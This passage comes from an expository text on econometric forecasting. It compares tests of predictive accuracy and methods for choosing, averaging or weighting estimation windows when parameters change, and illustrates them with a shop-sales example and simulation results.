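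Real predictability is easiest to detect when forecasting starts early in the sample, at least if the relationship is stable, because this leaves more forecasts to test. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, reach a similar rule of thumb, that there should be at least as many forecasts to score as observations in the first estimation sample, and perhaps many more. With 360 months of data, this rule excludes any window longer than 180 months.

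Hansen and Timmermann correct for the search with p-values instead of the raw statistics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the extra predictors are useless. Their reason for using it is clear from the behaviour of the raw statistic, which is the total reduction in squared error divided by the noise variance. With one useless predictor, constant noise variance and a test that starts after a fraction ρ of the sample, its large-sample distribution is that of

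$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\big(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2\big) + \log\rho ,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The log term is the accuracy lost by estimating an unnecessary coefficient. At ρ = 0.1 the statistic has a mean of −2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.9, and at ρ = 0.9 these are −0.1 and 0.6. Taking the largest raw value would therefore compare numbers on different scales. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value across all starting points has to be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level.

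They then tested whether the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, predicts monthly US stock returns. Tests that started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s consistently gave p-values below 5% to 10%, while tests that started earlier or later gave no significant results. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, which the correction raises to more than 10%. For the dividend yield, the smallest p-value was below 0.1%, which remains significant after the correction.

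Hansen and Timmermann's analysis explains more about why the starting point matters, but it covers only expanding windows and models that contain the benchmark. Rossi and Inoue's method also covers rolling windows and separate models, so it is more relevant to choosing W.

### True parameters or estimated ones

In one simulation, Rossi and Inoue compared two models that would be equally accurate if their coefficients were known, but gave one of them four irrelevant predictors. With 50 observations, the sup test found a difference in 37.5% of samples. Whether these findings are false depends on what the test is meant to compare. They are false if it compares the models at their true coefficients, but the model with irrelevant predictors does forecast worse when its coefficients must be estimated from so little data.

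Kenneth West developed the theory for the first kind of comparison in 1996. This comparison uses the forecasts to estimate how accurate the models would be at their true parameters, as if the researcher had unlimited data for estimation. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006), Giacomini and White instead compare forecasting methods, including how each model is estimated. They keep W fixed as the number of forecasts grows, so estimation error never disappears.

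Suppose a series has a constant mean of 0.2 and a noise variance of 1. One forecaster always predicts zero, and another uses a rolling mean.

| Window length W | MSFE of zero | MSFE of rolling mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

In West's approach, the two models differ at every window length because the true mean is not zero. In Giacomini and White's, the result depends on the window length, with zero the better forecast at W = 10, the rolling mean better at W = 100, and a tie at W = 25. Clark and McCracken's statistic for nested models behaves like West's approach here, because its numerator averages 0.04 per forecast at every window length. With enough forecasts, it therefore favours the rolling mean even at W = 10, where the rolling mean forecasts worse.

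West's approach is right for an economist who wants to know whether interest rates contain any information about exchange rates. The answer doesn't depend on the length of the available record, so a useful predictor should not fail the test because the sample was too short to estimate its coefficient well. A central bank deciding which forecast to use next month needs Giacomini and White's comparison, because estimation error will affect the accuracy of whichever forecast it chooses.

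Giacomini and White's case is even stronger for window length. If the process is stable, the same model has the same true parameters under either window, so there is no difference for West's approach to test. West's theory also assumes a stable process, whereas Giacomini and White's allows the process to change and treats the same model with two different windows as two forecasting methods.

### Problems with testing a fixed window

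Clark and McCracken explain that Giacomini and White's approach does not cover expanding windows, because their estimation error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The approach also requires W to be small relative to the number of forecasts, and there is little evidence on how small it must be.

The hypothesis of equal accuracy is also very narrow. In the example above, it holds only at W = 25. Rossi and Inoue therefore reverse their procedure for this case and take the smallest absolute statistic across the windows. They reject equal accuracy only if even that value is significant, which means that the methods differ in accuracy at every window in the range.

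A stricter version of the hypothesis requires equal expected accuracy at every date, given what the forecaster knows then. The difference between two squared errors is

$$(y-\hat y_1)^2 - (y-\hat y_2)^2 = (\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)\,(2y - \hat y_1 - \hat y_2) ,$$

so unless the forecasts are identical, the expected outcome must lie exactly halfway between them. For the shop in week 7, the expanding forecast was 13.5 and the rolling forecast was 16, so expected sales would have to be 14.75, and then the midpoint again every week after that.

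*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) argues that they cannot under rolling estimation. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2020) constructed a counterexample in which the expected outcome is always half the average of the last W values, and the competing forecasts are zero and that average. He considers it very unlikely to arise in economic data. When the forecaster's window differed from the one built into the process, the test for equal conditional accuracy mostly detected the difference in accuracy well under 25% of the time with up to 175 forecasts. Finding "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that a window is right.

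The version of the test that compares average accuracy over time is more natural, but it can also be unreliable. Zhu and Timmermann show that it can reject equal accuracy far more or less often than its nominal rate. McCracken's *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (2020) gives an example in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the two methods are equally accurate.

Clark and McCracken developed an alternative that also works with expanding windows. They simulate data in which an extra predictor improves forecasts just enough to offset the error added by estimating its coefficient, and use the results to set the threshold for significance. But the method compares a model with a smaller version of itself, so researchers cannot use it to choose between two windows for the same model.

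## Methods that select, average or replace the window

The formulas for the best window require the date and size of the last break, or the speed of the drift. Forecasters rarely know either, so they need methods that work from the data. Some methods pick one window, some average the forecasts from several, and some drop the window and choose a weight for each past observation. The objection to most of them is that they have to estimate something extra from recent observations, which are already scarce.

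### Cross-validation

Cross-validation chooses the window that would have forecast best in the recent past. Pesaran and Timmermann use this version:

1. Set aside the latest observations as a validation period.
2. For each candidate start date, forecast every observation in the validation period from the data between that start date and the period before.
3. Choose the start date with the lowest MSFE.
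4. Estimate the model on all the data from that date to the present, and make the forecast.

Suppose the shop owner does this at the end of week 8, with weeks 7 and 8 as the validation period.

| First week of data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE over weeks 7 and 8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

She would choose week 4, the first week after the rival shop closed, and forecast sales of 16 for week 9. But a small change in sales could have changed her choice. If she had sold 17 units in week 8 instead of 15, starting in week 5 would have given two perfect forecasts, and she would have dropped the useful observation from week 4.

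A longer validation period reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the mean is constant, a 60-period window is more accurate than a 10-period window, but the shorter window would still have the lower MSFE over 25 validation forecasts about a quarter of the time. Pesaran and Timmermann point out that a very long validation period favours windows that did well in the past over those that do well now.

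The validation period also limits how short the chosen window can be. If 25 of 100 observations are used for validation and the first forecast needs at least ten for estimation, the final window has to contain at least about 36 observations. If a break happened 25 observations ago, cross-validation cannot exclude all the data from before it.

### Using only the data after an estimated break

Another approach is to estimate when the last break happened and discard the data before it. Pesaran and Timmermann use a procedure by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, which divides the sample at the dates that give the model the best fit. They choose the number of breaks using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. If the procedure finds no break, the forecaster uses all the data.

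They compared this method with cross-validation and with a plain average of forecasts from windows of many lengths. In their simulations, a series depended on its own previous value (coefficient 0.9) and on the previous value of a predictor (coefficient 1). They generated 5,000 samples for each case. The table shows each method's MSFE relative to that of forecasts using the full sample of 100 observations.

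| What changes | Break after observation | Data after estimated break | Cross-validation | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Persistence, 0.9 to 0.7 | 25 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.736 |
| | 50 | 0.630 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| | 75 | 0.649 | 0.815 | 0.732 |
| Predictor's coefficient, 1 to 1.5 | 25 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| | 50 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| | 75 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
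| Predictor's coefficient, 1 to 2 | 25 | 0.719 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| | 50 | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.546 |
| | 75 | 0.400 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Standard deviation of noise, 1 to 4 | 25 | 1.036 | 1.030 | 1.034 |
| | 50 | 1.104 | 1.033 | 1.039 |
| | 75 | 1.207 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

When there is no break, these methods raise the MSFE by 2% to 3%, which is small compared with the possible gains. With 200 observations, the increase falls to 0.2% for the estimated break, 2.0% for cross-validation and 1.6% for averaging.

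Estimating the break works best when the break is large, because large breaks are easy to find. After the smaller change in the predictor's coefficient, averaging did better than estimating the break at all three dates. Cross-validation did relatively badly after most late breaks, when its minimum window was long enough to include data from before the break.

Discarding data did the most harm when only the noise increased, which is when an expanding window is best. After a late increase in noise, the estimated-break method raised the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 21%.

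In the simulations, forecasters also lost accuracy by having to estimate the break date. When the predictor's coefficient rose to 1.5 after observation 75, a forecaster who knew the date and used only later data would have had a relative MSFE of 0.750, compared with 0.863 using an estimated date. Even when the coefficient rose to 2 instead, the average estimated date was observation 62.

Pesaran and Timmermann also tried a method that uses an estimate of the break's size to decide how many older observations to include. It was usually slightly less accurate than discarding them all, although in theory it should be more accurate. After the large late break, its relative MSFE was 0.429, compared with 0.400 for discarding them. The errors in the estimated break size outweighed the benefit of the extra data.

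They consider it more robust to estimate the break date first and then use cross-validation to choose a start date no later than the first observation after the break. When there was no break, this combination raised the MSFE by only 0.6%. It still did poorly after late breaks because it has the same minimum window.

A second break can make the oldest data useful again if it returns a parameter to its earlier value. When persistence fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.5, cross-validation reduced the MSFE by 47%. When persistence fell to 0.7 but then returned to 0.9, the reduction was only 7%, because many early observations in the full sample resembled current ones.

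### The plug-in rule

Inoue and colleagues designed a rule for parameters that change smoothly. It estimates the current parameters with a more flexible method, then looks for the window that agrees with them:

1. Test whether the parameters are constant. If the test does not reject this, use all the data.
2. Otherwise, choose a preliminary window by cross-validation. Within it, fit a model whose coefficients move along a straight line over time, and note their values at the forecast date.
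3. For each candidate window length, estimate the ordinary rolling regression and make a forecast.
4. Choose the window whose forecast is closest to the forecast from the coefficients in step 2.

For the shop, a straight line fitted to all eight weeks of sales reaches 17.4 in week 8. The four-week average, 16.5, is the rolling mean closest to this value, so the rule would choose W = 4. Sales jumped once and then levelled off, but the fitted line rises steadily and so overestimates the current mean.

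Step 4 makes the final forecast depend heavily on the preliminary estimate. If a candidate window gives almost the same forecast as the preliminary model, the rule selects it, whether or not that forecast is good. Limiting the range of candidates offers some protection against extreme values. In one version with 200 observations, Inoue and colleagues considered only windows of about 51 to 137.

The rule is provably as good as choosing the window with knowledge of the true parameters, if the sample is large enough and the parameters change smoothly. In simulations with 100 and 200 observations, it did well under smooth change and was competitive after sudden breaks. It did not match choosing with known parameters, because the preliminary estimates added noise.

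Inoue and colleagues forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014 and compared the rule with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth one quarter ahead, the rule often reduced the root MSFE, by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation, it hardly ever beat the fixed window at short horizons.

They suggest that the parameters of the inflation models were too stable for the rule to help. This is only a partial explanation, because the rule uses all the data when its test finds no instability, and the longer sample should then forecast better than a 40-quarter window. That advantage would be small, however, because the models have only a few coefficients to estimate.

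The rule also did less well during the 2007–2009 recession, a result that Inoue and colleagues attribute to an outlier. It is limited to one window for the whole model, although some coefficients may change faster than others.

### When the predictors are estimates too

Economists often condense many data series into a few common factors and use them to forecast. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the plug-in rule to models of this kind. In these models, the window length affects the estimated factors as well as the regression coefficients. The extended rule re-estimates the factors for each candidate window. Its preliminary model allows for gradual change both in the regression and in how each series responds to the factors.

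The simulations used 1,000 samples for each case, with 100 series sharing one factor. The table shows results for 200 periods, given as root MSFE relative to that of the full sample. Each range covers two assumptions about the noise in the individual series.

| Change in the process | Original rule, treating factors as known | Extended rule | Best window if the truth were known |
|---|---|---|---|
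| None | 1.00–1.01 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.97–0.99 |
| One break halfway | 0.51–0.52 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.44–0.45 |
| Steady change | 0.64–0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The extended rule came close to the best possible choice and was clearly better than treating the factors as known. But the simulated changes were so large that the full sample was easy to beat. The factor's coefficient tripled and the constant rose from 1 to 5, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With 100 periods and no change, the extended rule raised the root MSFE by 2% to 4%. Djogbenou does not test the rule on real data.

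### Keeping the longest window that still fits

A forecaster can also adjust the window length for each forecast without modelling how the process changes. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) proposes using the longest window that does not fit recent data significantly worse than a shorter one.

To check a window of length k, the forecaster compares it with every shorter window of length i, computing the average loss of both estimates on the latest i observations. The shorter window's estimate always fits these observations at least as well, because it minimises the loss on them. The forecaster rejects the longer window if its average loss is higher by more than a threshold, then uses the longest window that passes all its comparisons.

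For a mean scored by squared error, the difference in fit is simply

$$(\bar y_k - \bar y_i)^2 ,$$

where $\bar y_k$ and $\bar y_i$ are the two averages. The longer average therefore has to stay close to all the shorter ones. The threshold shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/i, because a longer comparison window gives a more reliable average. It also rises with the number of parameters.

Suppose the shop owner sets the threshold at 9/i, the variance of an i-week average. At the end of week 8, the average of all eight weeks is 14.1 and the average of the last four is 16.5. Their squared difference is 5.6, above the threshold of 9/4 = 2.25, so she rejects the eight-week window. She also rejects the seven-week window but accepts the six-week window, which includes one week from before the break.

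The threshold matters a great deal in such a short record. She would use five weeks if she halved it and seven if she doubled it. Huang and Wang acknowledge that setting the threshold requires knowing the noise level. They multiplied it by a constant of 10 in one of their applications and 5 in the other.

The first application predicted daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria from 2016 to 2020, using the same day's weather. The adaptive rule was about as accurate as a 30-day window, the best of seven fixed lengths. This is useful because a forecaster would not have known in advance that 30 days was best. However, the test does not show that changing the window length improved on a well-chosen fixed one.

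The second application was deciding how many nurses to schedule each week, based on emergency visits for vomiting in New York City from 2019 to 2023. Having too few nurses cost more than having too many. The adaptive rule reduced the cost by 3% compared with the best fixed window and by 64% compared with the worst.

The rule can reject a window that would forecast well. In the earlier example, a crisis raised the mean by one noise standard deviation for ten periods and ended five periods ago, and a window of 100 did far better than shorter ones. But the crisis pulls the average of the last 15 observations about 0.57 standard deviations above the 100-period average. With a threshold equal to the variance of the shorter average, the rule would usually reject the window of 100.

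### Setting the threshold by resampling

Li and colleagues replace the hand-set threshold with one calculated from the data. For each comparison window of i observations, the procedure is:

1. Draw i observations at random from the window, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Estimate the forecast from this new sample.
3. Measure how much worse it fits the original i observations than their own estimate does.
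4. Repeat this many times, and use the 90th percentile of the results as the threshold.

This technique, the bootstrap, shows how much estimates vary from noise alone, so the threshold rises automatically when the data become more volatile. For data that are correlated over time, Li and colleagues draw blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones.

At the 90th percentile, each comparison should wrongly reject a longer window about 10% of the time when nothing has changed. A long window has to pass many comparisons, so its overall chance of being wrongly rejected can be higher. Li and colleagues accept that the method sometimes uses less data than it should.

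They tested it on simulated series of 2,000 observations, forecasting from observation 501 onwards. The table shows the total loss above that of a forecaster who knew the true parameters. The VaR forecasts are for the loss that should be exceeded 5% of the time.

| Forecast and change | Bootstrap rule | Huang and Wang's rule | Fixed window of 250 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, one shift | 17.9 | 14.8 | 85.6 | 501.9 |
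| Mean, two shifts in mean and variance | 64.2 | 297.8 | 422.9 | 1,201.8 |
| Mean, slow wave | 22.1 | 26.0 | 101.7 | 952.3 |
| VaR, one shift in the mean | 5.0 | 20.4 | 7.8 | 35.4 |
| VaR, random-walk mean | 5.4 | 24.9 | 4.9 | 26.1 |
| VaR, volatility process changes | 0.28 | 1.55 | 0.42 | 1.52 |

The bootstrap rule helped most when the variance changed too, because Huang and Wang's thresholds, with the constants used here, did not adjust to that change. Huang and Wang's rule was slightly better for the simple shift in the mean. For VaR with a random-walk mean, a fixed window of 250 was the best of the four.

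The shortest fixed window in the comparison was 250 observations, which is very long for forecasting these means. For the first row, where the mean shifted by two noise standard deviations, the formulas for a single break imply that the best fixed window, about 34 observations, would have had a total loss of about 23. The bootstrap rule's loss of 17.9 is 79% below that of the 250-observation window, but only about 22% below that of the best fixed window.

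Li and colleagues also forecast daily losses on the S&P 500 from December 2006 to October 2025, using data that began in 2005. The table shows the average forecast loss, in percent.

| Period | Bootstrap rule | Huang and Wang's rule | 250 days | 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.264 | 2.315 | 2.357 | 2.417 | 2.445 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.251 | 3.185 | 3.663 | 4.041 | 4.178 |
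| COVID-19 | 4.050 | 3.875 | 4.175 | 4.222 | 4.141 |
| 2025 US tariffs | 2.312 | 2.386 | 2.389 | 2.302 | 2.329 |

Over the whole period, the bootstrap rule's loss was 4% lower than the 250-day window's. Huang and Wang's rule did better in the financial crisis and the pandemic, and the 750-day window did best during the tariff episode. The results favour adaptive windows over fixed ones in the two largest crises, but three episodes are too few to rank the two adaptive rules. Li and colleagues do not report whether the differences are statistically significant.

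### Averaging forecasts from several windows

Window averaging avoids choosing a single length. For a mean, averaging forecasts from windows of 5 and 20 gives each of the latest five observations a weight of

$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac15 + \tfrac1{20}\Big) = 0.125 ,$$

and each observation at lags 6 to 20 a weight of ½ × 1/20 = 0.025. Old data still contribute, but each old observation counts for only a fifth as much as a recent one.

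Suppose the mean shifted five observations ago. The excess MSFE then depends on the break size λ as follows.

| Break size λ | W = 5 | W = 20 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.613 | 0.228 |

For a break of 0.5, the average beats the best single window, which has eight observations and an excess MSFE of 0.160. For the other two break sizes, the best single window does better, but not by much. Averaging has a general advantage under squared error because the average forecast's squared error cannot exceed the average of the individual squared errors.

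Equal weights also avoid most of the estimation problem, because the forecaster has to choose only which windows to include. Pesaran and Timmermann tried weighting each window's forecast by its past accuracy instead. When the break date was unknown, this did worse than equal weights in the simulations where the coefficients changed halfway through the sample or late in it. For example, when persistence fell to 0.7 halfway through, the relative MSFE was 0.761 with accuracy weights and 0.666 with equal weights. Accuracy weights did worse partly because the validation period ruled out the shortest windows.

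Pesaran and Pick calculated the effect of averaging forecasts from all windows of 5 to 100 observations. With no break, averaging raised the MSFE by only 0.008 noise variances compared with using all 100 observations. When a shift of one standard deviation had occurred 20 observations earlier, averaging reduced the MSFE by 0.38. Averaging over ten evenly spaced windows gave similar results.

They also compared averaging with using only the data after an estimated break. For shifts of up to 0.75 standard deviations, averaging had the lower MSFE, by 0.11 to 0.16 noise variances. For shifts of one standard deviation, estimating the break did better. This agrees with Pesaran and Timmermann's finding that a forecaster should try to date a break only if it is large.

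Pesaran and Pick then forecast weekly returns on futures contracts for 20 equity indices around the world. Averaging had the lowest mean root MSFE, ahead of rolling windows, expanding windows, exponential smoothing and estimated breaks. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, because weekly returns are volatile. The test therefore gives only weak support for averaging, though it suggests that averaging did not make the forecasts less accurate.

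Clark and McCracken's method combines just two forecasts, one from a rolling window and one from an expanding window. If the rolling forecast gets a share a and the expanding sample contains T observations, the weights for a mean are

$$\frac{a}{W} + \frac{1-a}{T} \;\text{ for lags 1 to } W, \qquad \frac{1-a}{T} \;\text{ for older observations.}$$

The method's weights change over time as data accumulate after a break. Pesaran and Pick describe the method as a limited version of window averaging, but it is more closely connected to the optimal weights.

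### The best weights after one break

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich found that the best weights after a single known break form a step, with a larger weight on every observation after the break than on every one before it. For a shift in the mean, a short derivation gives the size of the step. Let q be the total weight on the T − n observations before the break, leaving 1 − q for the n observations after it.

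The bias depends only on q and equals λq noise standard deviations. The variance depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all observations in the same regime have equal weights. The excess MSFE is therefore

$$\lambda^2 q^2 + \frac{q^2}{T-n} + \frac{(1-q)^2}{n} .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

$$q = \frac{T-n}{T + n(T-n)\lambda^2} .$$

Dividing by the number of observations in each regime gives the individual weights:

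$$w_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{T + n(T-n)\lambda^2}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1+(T-n)\lambda^2}{T + n(T-n)\lambda^2} .$$

If λ is zero, every observation gets a weight of 1/T. With 100 observations, a break of size λ = 0.5 and five observations since the break, each observation after the break gets a weight of 0.113 and each earlier one gets 0.0046.

The weights in Clark and McCracken's combination of rolling and expanding windows also have a single step. If the rolling window starts exactly at the break, the right split between the two windows reproduces these optimal weights. In the example, that split is 54% for the five-observation window and 46% for the expanding one.

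Like the best window, λ has to be estimated from the data, which is difficult with only five observations since the break. Estimates of 0.05 and 0.95 would both be unsurprising when the true value is 0.5. The correct weights give an excess MSFE of 0.113. Weights based on an estimate of 0.95 give 0.143, and weights based on 0.05 give 0.230, which is worse than the 0.200 from using only the five new observations.

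### Several breaks

After several breaks, the most recent data should not always get the most weight. In the crisis example above, the best weights total 94% for the 85 pre-crisis observations, 1% for the ten crisis observations, and about 5% for the five latest.

An old observation should sometimes get more weight than a newer one. Suppose the current regime has ten observations, the 60 before it had a mean one noise standard deviation above the current mean, and the 30 before those had a mean one standard deviation below it. The forecaster can use all 100 observations to reduce noise if each of the oldest 30 gets twice the weight of each of the next 60, so that the high and low regimes cancel.

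Minimising the squared bias plus variance gives each current observation a weight of 0.011, each high observation 0.007 and each low observation 0.015. The low observations, which are the oldest, get the largest weights because there are only half as many of them to offset the high ones. The excess MSFE is 0.011, compared with 0.1 when using only the ten current observations.

These weights would be dangerous in practice, because the more detail they use about past breaks, the more they depend on correct estimates of those breaks. If the oldest regime's mean were equal to the current mean, the biases would not cancel and the excess MSFE would rise to 0.21, about twice that from using the current data alone.

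Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich therefore also propose robust weights, which average the optimal weights over the possible break dates. To see their general shape, suppose that the last break is equally likely to have happened at any date and is large enough for the forecaster to ignore everything before it. If it happened n observations ago, each observation since then should get 1/n. Averaging over all values of n gives

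$$w_j = \frac1T \sum_{n=j}^{T} \frac1n .$$

With 100 observations, the robust weights are 0.052 at lag 1, 0.024 at lag 10 and 0.007 at lag 50. Averaging equally across all windows of 1 to 100 observations gives the same weights. Window averaging is therefore sensible when the forecaster knows nothing about the date of a large break. In simulations by Inoue and colleagues, the robust weights did well in models with a single parameter.

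### Choosing the rate of discounting

A forecaster can also keep exponential smoothing's simple pattern of weights and use the data to choose how fast they decline. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, select the rate by cross-validation. The forecaster tries several rates, computes the past forecasts each would have produced, and keeps the rate with the lowest average error. Inoue and colleagues note that the method covers models without predictors.

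Suppose the shop owner starts with the average of the first three weeks and compares three values of γ.

| Discount factor γ | MSFE, weeks 4–8 | MSFE, weeks 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 14.5 | 6.4 |

Over all five weeks, she would choose 0.2, which puts 80% of the weight on the latest week. This helped her adjust after the rival shop closed, but 0.5 did slightly better in the last two weeks, when sales had levelled off. The chosen rate reflects how much the series changed during the validation period, so it suits a process that keeps changing at a similar pace better than one that breaks and then settles.

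### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes | Where it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | The best start date in the validation period is still the best | Moderate or large breaks with enough data since | Noise decides close comparisons, and the validation period rules out short windows |
| Data after an estimated break | The coefficients changed suddenly, at a date the data reveal | Large breaks | Misses or misdates small breaks, and discards good data when only the noise changes |
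| Plug-in rule | Coefficients change smoothly | Gradual change, including in factor models | Copies errors in the preliminary estimate, and can do badly around outliers |
| Stability rule | The noise level is known well enough to set a threshold | Calm periods interrupted by sudden change | Depends on the threshold, and can reject useful data from before a temporary crisis |
| Bootstrap threshold | Resampling recent data shows how much estimates vary by chance | Changes in variance and forecasts of large losses | Repeated comparisons can shorten the window unnecessarily |
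| Window averaging | No single window is clearly best | Small breaks, or breaks at unknown dates | Keeps too much old data after a large break |
| Rolling and expanding combination | Recent data deserve extra weight, but old data remain useful | One break near the start of the rolling window | A poor share or window length puts the step in the wrong place |
| Optimal weights | The dates and sizes of the breaks are known | Well-measured breaks, including returns to an earlier regime | Errors in the estimated sizes can make forecasts worse than simply dropping old data |
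| Discounting at a chosen rate | Change continues at a similar pace | Steady drift | Discounts too fast after an isolated break has passed |
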